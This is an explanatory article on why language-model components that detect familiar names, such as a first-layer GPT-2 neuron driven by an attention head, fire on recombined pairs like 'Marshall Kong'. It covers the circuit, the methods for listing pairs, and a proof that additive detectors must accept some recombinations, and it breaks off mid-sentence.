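# Spurious recognition in language models: why a model's detectors of familiar names fire on unfamiliar ones

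## What it means for a language model to recognise a name

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some names and phrases, such as "Harry Potter", "Hong Kong" and "ice cream", appear so often in its training data that it learns them as units. Researchers have found recognisers inside these models, which are components whose activity signals that the current name is one the model has learned. Recognisers make mistakes, some of which follow a pattern.

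A post on the research forum LessWrong, *enumerating objects a model knows using entity detection*, describes a simple detector in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. The post lists word pairs that the detector accepts, including "Harry Potter", "Star Wars", "Elizabeth Warren" and "Hong Kong". The list also includes "Marshall Kong", which is probably not the name of a well-known person, place or film. The "Kong" presumably comes from "Hong Kong", and "Marshall" is common in names. "Orange Guard" is a clearer example because both of its likely sources, "Orange County" and "Coast Guard", are on the same list.

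A known pair is two words, or word pieces, that occurred together often enough in training for the model to learn them as a unit. A recombined pair takes one part from each of two known pairs. For example, "Michael Duncan" combines parts of the names of the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. Spurious recognition, or a false positive, occurs when a recogniser fires on an input that the model has not learned.

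### Inside a transformer

GPT-2, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which allows about 2.5 billion ordered pairs, but only a small share of these pairs appear in ordinary text. A common word is usually a single token that includes the space before it. Rarer words are split into several tokens, which explains entries such as "Joe Rog" (presumably the start of "Joe Rogan") on the GPT-2 list.

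For every token in the text, the model keeps a row of numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2 small. The row begins as a code for the token and its position. Each layer then computes something from the row and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the starting code and the outputs of all the layers so far, so a researcher can work out how much each earlier component contributed to a later quantity, such as the input to a neuron.

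An attention head lets one position in the text read information from earlier positions. Where it looks depends on a matching score. Write x_b for the state at the current token and x_a for the state at an earlier one. The head multiplies x_b by one matrix of weights to get a "query" and x_a by another to get a "key", and the score is the dot product of the two:

score(a, b) = (W_Q x_b) · (W_K x_a)

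A function called softmax then turns the scores for all the available positions into positive weights that sum to one, so a head can put nearly all its attention on a single token or spread it over several. The head copies information using different matrices from the ones it uses for matching. The copying matrices turn x_a into a vector, and the head adds that vector, scaled by the attention weight, to the state at b. Heads usually work with only 64 or 128 numbers at a time, while the residual stream is several hundred numbers wide in small models and can be tens of thousands wide in large ones.

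Each layer also contains neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers in the residual stream by its own weights, sums the products, and is active when the sum is high enough. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, it stored more than two, in directions that overlapped. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature now looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Rare features are seldom active together, so the benefit of storing more of them often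 outweighs the interference.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to separate the features packed into a model's state. It rewrites the state at some point in the model as a weighted sum of directions from a list much longer than the number of dimensions in the state. A penalty keeps most of the weights at zero. Researchers then look at which inputs activate each direction and treat it as a candidate feature.

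### Recognition, recall and shortcuts

The idea that models carry a recognition signal came largely from research using sparse autoencoders. *localising recognition*, a revised version of the LessWrong post, describes the signal as a feature that activates when the current token is the last token of a known entity. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports such features in Google's Gemma 2 models, where they respond to films, cities, songs and basketball players alike. It describes recognition as detecting whether the model can recall facts about the entity.

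Detecting that one can recall something is different from recalling it. The recognition signal for "Michael Jordan" need not contain anything about basketball or identify which person the name refers to. Other components seem to identify the person. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons selective for single entities, using 200 entities from a set of factual questions, and found them mostly in early layers. Suppressing the neurons for one entity produced what they call amnesia about that entity. So a model can have a signal that a name is familiar, a representation of the specific entity, and facts about that entity, and these can occur separately. A small model may recognise a name but have very little information to give about it. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of the Polish model family Bielik, the familiarity signal was already close to its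 ceiling at 1.5 billion parameters, but the ability to answer questions about familiar entities without inventing details was poor at that size and improved steeply up to 11 billion.

A recogniser may accept "Marshall Kong" because it uses a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under different conditions. For example, an image classifier that seems to recognise cows may fail on a cow at the beach because it has learned to look for grass. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always in the top right or bottom left. The network learned the locations, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. As long as the test pictures resemble the training pictures, judging by location gives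 the same answers as judging by shape, so it is impossible to tell from the test score which rule the network learned.

Language models can pick up shortcuts from names too. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes a classifier trained on text in which particular names had been planted. Attention heads in the later layers came to focus on those names and change the predicted label. Switching off these heads removed much of the effect.

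For recognition, a shortcut is a test that gives the same answer as "has the model learned this name?" on training text but not elsewhere. Checking separately whether the first word often begins names and whether the last word often ends them would be a shortcut, to the extent that training text rarely combines the first word of one name with the last word of another.

This idea is hard to apply to GPT-2. Geirhos and colleagues remark that the intended solution "is clearly in the eye of the beholder". In the star-and-moon case, someone had at least labelled the pictures, but nobody gave GPT-2 labels for known and unknown names. It learned to predict the next token, and a neuron that fires on "Marshall Kong" may serve that purpose well. The firing is an error only relative to the researcher's concept of a known name. That concept is still useful when somebody uses the recogniser to list what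 the model has learned, or when later parts of the model depend on the recogniser's signal as evidence that the name is known.

### Three levels of error

A false positive can occur in a single component, in the model's internal state as a whole, or in what the model writes. Evidence of a false positive in one of these places is weak evidence of one in the others.

"Marshall Kong" is an example of recognition at the component level, and even there the evidence is slightly indirect. The name comes from a list of word pairs that should set off the detector, calculated from the model's weights on the assumption that the relevant head attends only to the previous word.

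The detector's response to "Marshall Kong" doesn't show that GPT-2 as a whole treats the name as known. The detector is in the first of twelve layers, and its main neuron is one of several that respond to known names. *enumerating objects a model knows using entity detection* leaves open whether such names "genuinely confuse the model" or whether later layers correct the error. Later layers might be able to, because Ferrando and colleagues found that in the smaller Gemma 2 model, the features that best separate known from unknown entities are in the middle layers rather than the early ones. But Gemma 2 is a different model, and a better signal in later layers doesn't prove that they corrected the earlier error.

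At the output level, the model says it knows the name, or states facts about a person it has never learned about. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) asked three commercial models whether they recognised a given name as that of a specific real person, and told them not to guess. Some names paired a celebrity's first name with a different surname, some paired the celebrity's surname with a different first name, and some were synthetic and unrelated to the celebrity.

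| Share of names the model claimed to know | Celebrity's first name | Celebrity's surname | Synthetic name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.0% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.5% | 11.0% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 9.3% | 14.5% |

False claims of recognition are fairly common in two of the models, and sharing a first name or surname with a celebrity doesn't make them more common. The synthetic names presumably also combine ordinary first names and surnames, so this compares one kind of recombined name with another and can't show that recombination is harmless inside these models. A model can also claim to know a name without inventing facts about it. In a different test, Wang and Song gave the models short texts that said nothing about a person's work and asked for the person's occupation. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's real occupation for 17.0% of the celebrities'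 exact names, and never for names that shared only the first name or only the surname.

A model's output also does not reliably show whether it recognised a name. The Bielik models wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes while their internal activity carried a nearly perfect "unknown" signal, so an invented fact need not come from spurious recognition. A model can properly refuse to answer without having detected that the name is unfamiliar. *HalluLens* (2025), a test of how often models accept nonexistent things as real, includes nonsensical names of medicines. Google's Gemma models declined to answer about these, but they decline to give information about real medicines too.

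All of this assumes that the component really is a recogniser. Sometimes a feature seems to misfire only because its description is poor. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of neurons and features, gives two automatic descriptions of one GPT-2 small neuron. According to GPT-4 Turbo, it responds to words for personal names or locations; according to GPT-5, it responds to mentions of a particular NBA player and to runs of repeated numerals. Activity on a place name would fit the first description but look like an error under the second. Another GPT-2 entry on Neuronpedia is labelled "Words related to Harry Potter", with a user's note that it often fires on the word before. Somebody who took the label literally would wrongly count many of these activations as false positives.

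The sparse autoencoder can also be at fault. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests sparse autoencoders on artificial data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Because the researchers know which features are present, they can score each autoencoder feature by precision (the share of its firings that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it detects). Nobody knows which features are present in a real model, so a claim of spurious recognition needs separate evidence that the component generally distinguishes known from unknown inputs before anyone counts its exceptions.

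### What counts as known

Whether a detector has fired falsely depends on which names the model knows, and there are at least three reasonable ways to decide that.

The most direct criterion is whether the name occurs in the training text. This needs a threshold, since a model may read a pair of words once and retain nothing. It also requires access to the text, and OpenAI did not release GPT-2's training data, so researchers commonly use an open imitation called OpenWebText. Some pairs are hard to classify. "Madison Garden", which is on the GPT-2 list, consists of two words that appear in "Madison Square Garden" but not next to each other. "Michael Duncan" is also a doubtful case, because text about the actor Michael Clarke Duncan may well leave out his middle name.

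Another way is to ask the model for facts. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped everything in between, which removes the borderline cases, and they admit that a model might guess some attributes correctly or miss the ones they asked about. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) is stricter and requires the model to produce a specific, correct fact that it could not have guessed or taken from the question. The study tests each name on 36 models and reports the share that succeed, so a score of 0.12 means about four models knew the name.

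Whether a model recalls a fact also depends on how the question is asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes encoding a fact from knowing it. A model *encodes* a fact if it reproduces the fact in some context close to the original training text. It *knows* the fact only if it recalls it under every phrasing and in either direction of the question. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) similarly distinguishes remembering the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" from knowing that Paris is the capital. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that the same fact depends on different parameters in different tasks, so there is not always a single stored item to find.

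The remaining option, suggested by a commenter on the LessWrong post, is to give the model a first token and see which second token it predicts. This works well for "Barack", which "Obama" often follows, but badly for "Michael", which many surnames can follow. Suppose, for illustration, that "Michael" is always followed by one of a hundred equally common surnames. A perfect predictor would give each surname a probability of 1%, so a 10% cut-off would reject all hundred names, including Michael Jordan. The phrase "of the" would easily pass the same cut-off, though it is not a name.

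A misspelled name can count as known by one of these standards and unknown by another. The string "Michael Joordan" is rare or absent in training text, so by occurrence it is unknown, and in Gemma 2 the feature for unknown entities fires on it. Yet when Wang and Song changed celebrities' names by a single edit, their three models connected the altered name with the right celebrity in 66% to 95% of cases. By occurrence, that is a false positive, though we would credit a person who did the same with reading past a typing error.

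None of these standards is the same as existence. The familiarity signal in Bielik gives similar scores to obscure real people and invented ones. That is a fault in a test of who exists, but it is correct if the model has learned about neither group.

Occurrence is the fairest standard for the GPT-2 detector. The detector works mainly from two adjacent tokens in the first layer, before the model could have retrieved any facts about the name, so it makes little sense to count a detection as wrong because GPT-2 can't give a birthplace. Recall is the better standard for features in the middle of a larger model, because researchers selected those features by testing recall. False-positive rates (the share of unknown inputs that a recogniser accepts) measured by these two standards are therefore not comparable, even when they come from the same list of names.

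## A circuit in GPT-2 that recognises known word pairs

The detector that accepts "Marshall Kong" centres on one neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 small, labelled 0.2946 (layers are counted from zero). Nearly everything known about its role in recognition comes from the LessWrong post *enumerating objects a model knows using entity detection*, online by spring 2025, and its revision, *localising recognition*, online by November of that year. The original reports how many word pairs pass each stage of filtering and roughly how many of the remaining pairs look false. The revision explains the mechanism more fully and gives a more explicit method for finding the neuron.

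### Finding the neuron

In the rewrite, the author started with five known pairs ("George Bush", "hot dog", "Social Security", "real estate" and "Air Force") and five unknown ones ("Shark car", "Hot cat", "Arctic vine", "Time swing" and "Bottle Loop"). The author held back two phrases from each group as a check and looked for neurons with an activation above 0 on every known phrase and below 0.05 on every unknown one. The search found one neuron, 0.2946, in the first layer.

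Ten phrases are very few for a search of this size. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and some could pass by luck. If every neuron were active on a random fifth of all phrases, about a dozen of the 3,072 would pass a test on three known and three unknown phrases. With all ten phrases, the expected number drops to about 0.3, which is low but not negligible. The author accepts that the sample is tiny and relies on testing whether a candidate also picks out known pairs not used in the search, as a real recogniser should.

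The author had also found the neuron before running this test. The original describes a small set of neurons, including 0.2946, that fire on known names and were found "through experimentation". In a comment under the post, the author recalls using fewer than five examples and then checking the neuron on Neuronpedia. Two of the five known phrases in the rewrite, "Air Force" and "real estate", were already on the original's list of pairs that the neuron fires on. So the ten-phrase test is better read as a demonstration than as an independent discovery.

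The original's measurement is more informative. The neuron's activation is typically around 2.0 on known pairs and minimal on unknown ones. On most inputs, few first-layer neurons reach 2.0. The neuron also fails to respond to some known names. This may be why the original mentions several such neurons but only one passes the rewrite's test, which requires a response to all five known phrases.

The unknown phrases are easy to reject, which is a bigger problem for studying recombined pairs. Words like "vine", "swing" and "Loop" seldom end a name, so a neuron that responded only to the second word might reject most of these phrases. A harder test would recombine words from the known phrases, giving "George Force", "Air estate" and "Social Bush". "Hot cat" comes closest, but "cat" isn't an obvious second half either. The ten phrases therefore can't show whether the neuron distinguishes "Michael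 Jordan" from "Michael Duncan".

### What feeds the neuron

The input to a first-layer neuron is a rescaled sum of a constant, the code of the current token, and the outputs of the layer's twelve attention heads. The rescaling doesn't change the relative sizes of these parts.

In the rewrite, the author sorts the heads by where they attend. Heads 3, 4 and 7 attend mainly to nearby tokens. Heads 1 and 5 are "duplicate token" heads, which attend to copies of the current token. Their output is mostly more information about that token, so the author groups it with the token's own code. (The original mentions only head 1 in this role.) The other seven heads attend mostly to tokens further back, and the author leaves them out because distant words can't help to decide whether the last two tokens belong together.

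Head 7 matters most of the three local heads. It raises the neuron's input substantially when the phrase is known and lowers it when the phrase is unknown. At the second word of a pair, it attends almost entirely to the first word if the pair is known, but spreads its attention over about five tokens if the pair is unknown. According to its caption, the chart comparing the heads uses ten known and ten unknown inputs, so the author may have examined more phrases than the ten in the text, though the sample is still small.

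One head can behave in both ways because its attention depends on distance as well as content. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, separates these two influences for the first layer of GPT-2 small. To a good approximation, when the current token is b, the attention on the token t_i at position i is

a_i = p_i m(t_i, b) / Σ_j p_j m(t_j, b)

Here p_i depends on how far back the token t_i is, and m(t_i, b) depends on how well t_i matches b. The match factor m is the exponential of a matching score, so a moderate difference in scores becomes a large difference in attention. For a local head such as head 7, p_i is large only for a few recent tokens. The head spreads its attention over all of these tokens unless one matches b strongly, in which case that token receives nearly all the attention.

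In the original, most known pairs have matching scores about 4 above the average. If that figure is on the scale that softmax uses, a matching token gets e^4, or about 55, times the weight of an average token at the same distance. Assuming for simplicity that the matching token is one of five nearby tokens with equal distance weights, it would receive 55/59, or 93%, of the attention, which agrees with "almost entirely".

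The seven omitted heads can still affect the neuron. Gibson shows that six of them together roughly summarise the surrounding text, and that many first-layer neurons respond to this summary. For example, neuron 0.704 is active in Commonwealth English but not in American English. The original work notes that Neuronpedia's examples for 0.2946 lean towards American topics, and the long-range heads might be the reason. If so, the same pair could make the neuron fire in one article and not in another. The original work treats the neuron's other preferences as irrelevant to listing known pairs, because the recognition part can be calculated separately. That seems right for listing, but in a real sentence the neuron responds to the sum of the recognition part and its other inputs.

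### Three checks in one sum

With the long-range heads left out, the neuron's input when the current token is b is approximately

input = s(b) + Σ_i a_i v(t_i)

The term s(b) is the current token's own contribution, including what heads 1 and 5 add. The a_i are head 7's attention weights, and v(t) is the amount that a token t would add if it received all of head 7's attention. Gibson's general recipe for v(t) is to multiply the token's code by the head's copying matrices, take the dot product with the neuron's input weights, and rescale. In the first layer, if the effect of position is small, v is a fixed table with one number for each token in the vocabulary.

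The author of the rewrite describes the sum as an algorithm with three checks:

1. The current token is a likely second half of a known pair. This is the job of s(b), which should be high for "Kong" or "estate".
2. The current token matches the one before it. If it does, head 7 focuses on the previous token. If it doesn't, the attention spreads out.
3. The previous token is a likely first half. Words such as "Hong" and "Michael" should have a high v, while "of", "the" and most other words have a negative one.

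The neuron adds up the results of the checks, so a high score on one can make up for a mediocre score on another.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Let s(b) be 1 for a likely second half, let v be +2 for any likely first half and −1 for any other word (filler), and let the neuron fire when its input exceeds 2. If head 7 gives a share A of its attention to one likely first half and the rest to filler, the input is 1 + 2A − (1 − A) = 3A, so the neuron fires when A exceeds 2/3.

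| Illustrative case | Attention on first halves | Input | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known pair | 0.9 | 2.7 | yes |
| Unknown pair, no match | 0.2 | 0.6 | no |
| Unknown pair, accidental match | 0.8 | 2.4 | yes |
| Text made only of first halves | 1.0 | 3.0 | yes |

In the third case, when head 7 is at "Duncan" in "Michael Duncan", its matching score between "Duncan" and "Michael" might happen to be high. "Duncan" is a plausible second half and "Michael" is an excellent first half, so only a poor match could have kept the neuron from firing. Without head 7's attention, the neuron would add a score for one word to a score for the other, and such a sum can't in general separate known pairs from recombined ones.

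The last case is an attack proposed in the rewrite, with no reported test. If every token in the text is a likely first half, it doesn't matter where head 7 attends, because each token adds the same +2. A string such as "Hong Star Orange Michael Duncan" would then activate the neuron even if "Duncan" matched none of the words before it. Ordinary prose is full of articles, prepositions and other words with negative values, which lower the total when attention spreads out. With the same invented numbers and attention spread evenly over five tokens, four of the five would have to be first halves for the neuron to fire. That seldom happens in a normal sentence, though a long list of names might come closer.

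Head 7's attention can separate known from unknown pairs only because most text contains plenty of filler. This separation also depends on the matching scores being right. In principle, head 7 could match each second half with its own first halves and treat all other words alike, but its matching matrix probably has too few dimensions to do this exactly.

### Turning the circuit into a list

The formula makes it possible to list the pairs that the neuron should accept without running the model on any text. It uses only three quantities for each pair: the matching score, v for the first token, and s for the second.

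The original starts with all 2.5 billion ordered pairs of tokens. For each second token, the filter keeps only the first tokens whose matching score is about 4 above average and higher than the second token's score with itself. Without the second condition, head 7 would generally attend to the current token instead of the previous one. About a million pairs remain, or one in 2,500, with an average of 20 possible first tokens for each second token.

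The author found that the matching step alone left "lots of nonsense bigrams" (a bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens) and too much noise to find interesting examples. The author then calculated how far each remaining pair would push neuron 0.2946 and dropped those below a threshold, which made the results much cleaner. For the published list of 192 entries, the author kept only pairs in which both tokens begin with a space, as these tend to be proper nouns, and chose a threshold that made the list short enough to print. The author reports that lower thresholds do not make the list significantly worse.

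The second step has a weakness that matters for recombined pairs. To save time, the author assumes that head 7 gives all its attention to the first token of every pair that passed the matching step. The calculation then reduces to s(b) + v(a), which is the same whether the pair passed barely or easily. The author considers this acceptable because work with sparse autoencoders suggests a sharp boundary between known and unknown entities. But the clearest results of that kind, from Ferrando and colleagues, concern the middle layers of Gemma 2. They don't show that the boundary is sharp in the first layer of GPT-2, where this neuron receives information from little more than two tokens.

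Some entries could therefore be errors of the filter rather than the neuron. Running the listed pairs through GPT-2 and recording the neuron's activation would settle this, but neither version reports that test. Gibson gives no accuracy figure for the recognition circuit, and none exists elsewhere, but it did make a comparable check on an approximation for the long-range heads. Over 1,000 texts, the approximation's estimates had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true contributions to the neurons in question.

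The filter in the rewrite handles attention more carefully. It puts each pair after the same generic text and requires head 7 to give the first token a minimum share of its attention. This minimum share and the neuron's threshold come from a small set of known pairs. The whole process takes less than a second on a T4, a modest graphics processor.

The speed is less of an advantage than it sounds. A researcher could instead run all 2.5 billion pairs through the model and apply a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state. The circuit method also has to compute a matching score for every pair, so the work grows with vocabulary size in the same way. It is faster only because each calculation takes much less computation. The gain could be larger for longer names. There are more than 100 trillion possible three-token sequences, and the author suggests, in a comment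 on the original, that a circuit for longer phrases might make it unnecessary to try them all. Nobody has reported such a circuit.

The author built the filter mainly to validate the circuit rather than to gain speed. If the account of heads and checks were badly wrong, the filter should produce rubbish.

### What the lists contain

Much of the output consists of real names and phrases. The list in the original includes "Tony Blair", "Planned Parenthood", "Boston Globe", "fossil fuels" and "Sandy Hook". The 260-entry list in the rewrite includes "Tom Brady", "Industrial Revolution", "glass ceiling" and "Chicago Tribune". None of these was among the ten phrases, and the calculation used no text corpus.

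Both lists also contain word pairs that GPT-2 is unlikely to have learned as units. The original has "Capitol dioxide", "Mechanical Manning", "Cape Peterson" and "Serge Bryant". The rewrite has "Samsung Davis", "Pope Anna", "Magic Tesla" and "electrical flowers".

The only estimate of the proportions is an impression that "feels like at least 50%" of the pairs in the original's list are real. The rewrite gives no estimate for its own list, and neither version includes a labelled count. Even if half the pairs are not real, the list is good evidence that the circuit detects real pairs. Suppose, generously, that GPT-2 knows a million pairs. A random draw from all possible pairs would then find a known one about once in 2,500 tries, so a list that is half real does more than a thousand times better than chance. A neuron that had passed the ten-phrase test by luck would be very unlikely to produce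 such a list.

The estimate is much less informative about how often the neuron is wrong, because it measures precision at one threshold, not the false-positive rate. It also doesn't show how many known pairs are missing. The two lists share only four entries with identical spelling: "Final Fantasy", "Super Bowl", "NC affiliate" and "Mountain Caller". None of the five known phrases that the author used in the rewrite appears on that version's list, where the nearest entry is "social Security". The author describes it as a small list for demonstration, so a pair's absence isn't evidence that GPT-2 doesn't know it.

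Some first tokens appear suspiciously often. "Serge" begins nine of the 192 entries in the original, including "Serge Johnson", "Serge Roberts" and "Serge sheets". Given the formula, the likely reason is that "Serge" has an unusually high v. If v in the invented example above is raised from 2 to 4, with full attention as the filter assumes, the second token's own contribution only needs to exceed −2. A word that rarely ends a name can then get through if it passes the matching step. The original doesn't report the value for "Serge", but anyone with the model's weights could check it.

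Another group of entries looks more like a side effect of the listing method. "Call Duty", "Ghost Shell", "Major Soccer" and "pir Caribbean" are *Call of Duty*, *Ghost in the Shell*, Major League Soccer and presumably *Pirates of the Caribbean* with their middle words missing. Head 7 attends over about the previous five tokens, so it could have learned a genuine connection between "Duty" and a "Call" two places earlier. The filter puts the two words side by side, although they would normally be separated in GPT-2's input.

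Names of people cause the most regular errors. In the original, the author estimates that the first layer treats about five pairs as known names for each famous person's surname. If only one of the five is real, precision for these names is about 20%, well below the 50% estimated for the whole list. The estimates don't necessarily conflict, since many entries aren't names of people and the printed list uses a strict threshold. No surname has close to five entries on that list. "Graham" appears twice, in "Billy Graham" and "Anton Graham".

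In the author's explanation, first names like "Michael" probably have high values of v because they occur in many known pairs. They therefore pass the third check easily whatever surname follows, and the surname of a famous person passes the first check. Only head 7's matching score can then distinguish the real name from the others, and the author suspects that it often fails to do so.

In the rewrite, the author calls the false entries "glitch entities" and explains them the same way, but more generally: head 7's matching matrix accidentally connects a second half with a first half that belongs to another pair. The author expects training not to remove these accidental matches because only a small share of token pairs ever occurs in text. The explanation fits the formula and the lists, but it was made after the fact. A direct test would compare the matching scores of "Hong Kong" and "Marshall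 Kong", and then of many other such pairs, to see whether the false ones pass because of an accidental match or because the filter ignores how weak the match is.

### What the recogniser might be for

The author guesses in the rewrite that GPT-2 has a recogniser because recognition helps to control interference. If the model stores many known pairs in superposition, a phrase such as "Michael Duncan" could weakly activate what it has stored about both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. A separate signal for known pairs would let later layers ignore these weak activations when the signal was absent.

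The signal doesn't fail on most recombined pairs, which are the ones most likely to cause such interference. The matching step removes all but one in 2,500 of the possible pairs, and many recombined pairs must be among those it removes. A signal that caught most of the interference could still be useful, even if it missed the accidental matches. The idea that GPT-2 uses the signal this way is a guess based only on the neuron's behaviour, as the author did not switch off the neuron or trace which later components read its output.

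It is also unclear how much one neuron's errors matter within its layer. In the original, the author expects the layer to combine several neurons of this kind for a more reliable signal. Combining them would remove many of the false positives if the neurons make different mistakes, but would help much less if they all depend on head 7, because they would then tend to fire on the same accidental matches.

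The method may not transfer easily to newer models. GPT-2 adds a code for each position to the code for each token, so distance can be separated from content. Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. Gibson points out that a head in such a model might match one token more strongly than another at some positions and less strongly at others. A single table of matching scores would then no longer describe the head, and researchers would need another way to list the pairs it responds to.

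## Why separate tests on two words accept pairs that never occurred

Without head 7, the GPT-2 detector would have to accept some recombined pairs, whatever scores it gave to the separate words. This can be proved for any component that only adds up evidence about individual words.

### The sum argument

Let f(a) be a detector's score for a as the first word of a pair, and g(b) its score for b as the second. The detector accepts the pair when f(a) + g(b) is above a threshold t. If it accepts both "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan", then

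f(Michael) + g(Jordan) > t

f(Tim) + g(Duncan) > t

and the four scores add up to more than 2t. The recombined pairs "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" use the same four scores, so

[f(Michael) + g(Duncan)] + [f(Tim) + g(Jordan)] > 2t

If neither bracket were above t, their sum couldn't be above 2t. The detector must therefore accept at least one of the recombined pairs.

Suppose the threshold is 10 and the scores are 7 for Michael, 5 for Jordan, 4 for Tim and 8 for Duncan. Both real names total 12 and "Tim Jordan" totals 9, but "Michael Duncan" passes with 15. Lowering Duncan's score to 3 or less would exclude "Michael Duncan", but Tim's score would then have to rise above 7 to keep "Tim Duncan", which would make "Tim Jordan" pass.

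The argument for detectors that add two scores also applies to a neuron whose input is the sum of a code for the first word and a code for the second, because its weights act on each code separately. It applies to multiplying two positive scores too, since the logarithm of a product is a sum. A pair of yes/no tests ("is this a common first half?" and "is this a common second half?") does worse, because it accepts both recombined pairs.

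The number of forced errors grows quickly with the number of known names. Suppose the detector accepts n known two-word names, and no word appears in more than one of them. Any two of these names force the detector to accept at least one false recombination. That recombination contains one word from each name, so different choices of two names produce different errors. There are n(n − 1)/2 such choices, so the detector makes at least that many errors, which is 4,950 for 100 names.

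If the detector accepts 100 known names, it also accepts at least half of their 9,900 recombined pairs. Its precision among all 10,000 combinations is therefore at most 100/5,050, or about 2%. A detector can reach this limit if the names are numbered from 1 to n, first name i scores i, surname j scores −j, and every pair with a sum of zero or more is accepted. It then accepts all the known names and exactly half of the recombined ones.

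A detector can avoid some of these errors by rejecting some known names. If it accepts only 10 of the 100, the minimum number of false acceptances falls to 45. Shared words also change the count, because a recombined pair may itself be a known name, which the detector should accept.

The list of 192 pairs from GPT-2 contains far fewer errors than the formula would require. The list's author roughly estimated that half the entries are real. If those 96 pairs share no words, a detector that only added the two words' scores would accept at least 4,560 recombinations of them, but the list has only 96 false entries. Some entries do share words, which lowers the bound, but the gap is large enough to suggest that head 7's matching score removes most of the errors that separate scores would cause.

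### What a joint test needs

A joint test has to respond to the combination of two words in a way that isn't the sum of its responses to each. One neuron can do this for one name. Let is_Michael be 1 if the first word is "Michael" and 0 otherwise, and define is_Jordan similarly for the second word. The neuron computes

ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

where ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 for "Michael Jordan" and 0 for everything else. The neuron still only adds and applies a threshold, but with a single known pair there is nothing to recombine, and n(n − 1)/2 is zero. A network could have one such neuron for every name and treat a pair as known if any of them is active. This works perfectly but needs as many neurons as there are names.

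A network can also use several neurons to recognise each name. *Computation in Superposition*, a LessWrong post on two handcrafted networks, describes one that recognises eight athletes with six neurons. Each neuron covers four athletes, and each athlete has three neurons. For example, one neuron covers Babe Ruth, Serena Williams, Peyton Manning and Lionel Messi. It adds 1 for any of their first names and 1 for any of their surnames, subtracts 1, and applies ReLU.

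On its own, this neuron is a poor recogniser. It outputs 1 for "Peyton Manning" but also for "Peyton Ruth". It accepts all 16 combinations of its four first names and four surnames, 12 of them wrongly. The network corrects these errors by adding the outputs of all six neurons, subtracting 2.5, and accepting a name only if the result is positive.

| Name | Neurons covering both words | Covering one word | Covering neither | Final score |
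|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Peyton Ruth | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Babe Jordan | 0 | 6 | 0 | −2.5 |

The proof above doesn't rule this out because the network applies ReLU before it adds up the neurons. Without ReLU, a neuron would contribute 1 if it covered both words, 0 if it covered one, and −1 if it covered neither. The total would be 3 − 3 for "Peyton Manning", 2 − 2 for "Peyton Ruth" and 0 for "Babe Jordan". Every name would get the same score, so the network's scores differ only because ReLU sets negative values to zero.

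Each athlete's three-digit binary code determines the choice of neurons, with one neuron for 0 and another for 1 at each digit. A recombined name whose two parts differ in d digits scores 0.5 − d. Of the 56 recombined names, 24 score −0.5, 24 score −1.5, and 8 score −2.5. The post suggests that such differences in margin may be related to hallucination in larger models, though eight names are too few to test this.

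Doubling the number of athletes adds only two neurons, so 64 athletes need 12. With 64 athletes, a known name activates six neurons and the nearest recombined names activate five. The gap is still only one neuron, but more neurons contribute noise, so the design becomes more fragile as it grows.

In theory, a network can also save neurons on a harder task, testing jointly for every pair of features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, a 2024 paper, considers a network that must compute the AND of every pair of m features, where each AND is 1 only if both features are present. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. When only a few features are present at a time, the paper's network needs a number of neurons that grows roughly as m^(2/3), if small errors are acceptable. For 1,000 features, m^(2/3) is 100, though constant and logarithmic factors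 could raise the number of neurons a lot. As in the athletes' network, each neuron in the paper's network covers a group of features, and it checks whether at least two of them are present.

### Scores that cancel

*Computation in Superposition* also describes training a six-neuron network on the eight athletes to see whether it would find the handcrafted design. The network only partly reproduced it. A couple of neurons added evidence for famous names, as in the handcrafted version, while others formed pairs that signalled "not famous" in an unexpected way.

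In this method, each first name has an arbitrary score and the matching surname has the opposite score. Babe might have +1 and Ruth −1, and Peyton +2 and Manning −2. The two scores in a pair add up to s, and one neuron computes ReLU(s) while the other computes ReLU(−s). For a known name, s is zero, so both neurons output zero. "Peyton Ruth" gives +1 and "Babe Manning" gives −1, so in each case one neuron is active and the network rejects the name.

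These same scores gave the fewest possible errors with a single threshold. That detector accepted every sum of zero or more, so it rejected "Babe Manning" but wrongly accepted "Peyton Ruth". Checking that the sum is neither too low nor too high removes the remaining errors. The researchers used this two-sided test in a second handcrafted network, which can recognise any number of names with two neurons.

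It works only if no first name or surname belongs to more than one known name. Suppose that Michael Jordan, Michael Johnson and DeAndre Jordan are all known. For their scores to cancel,

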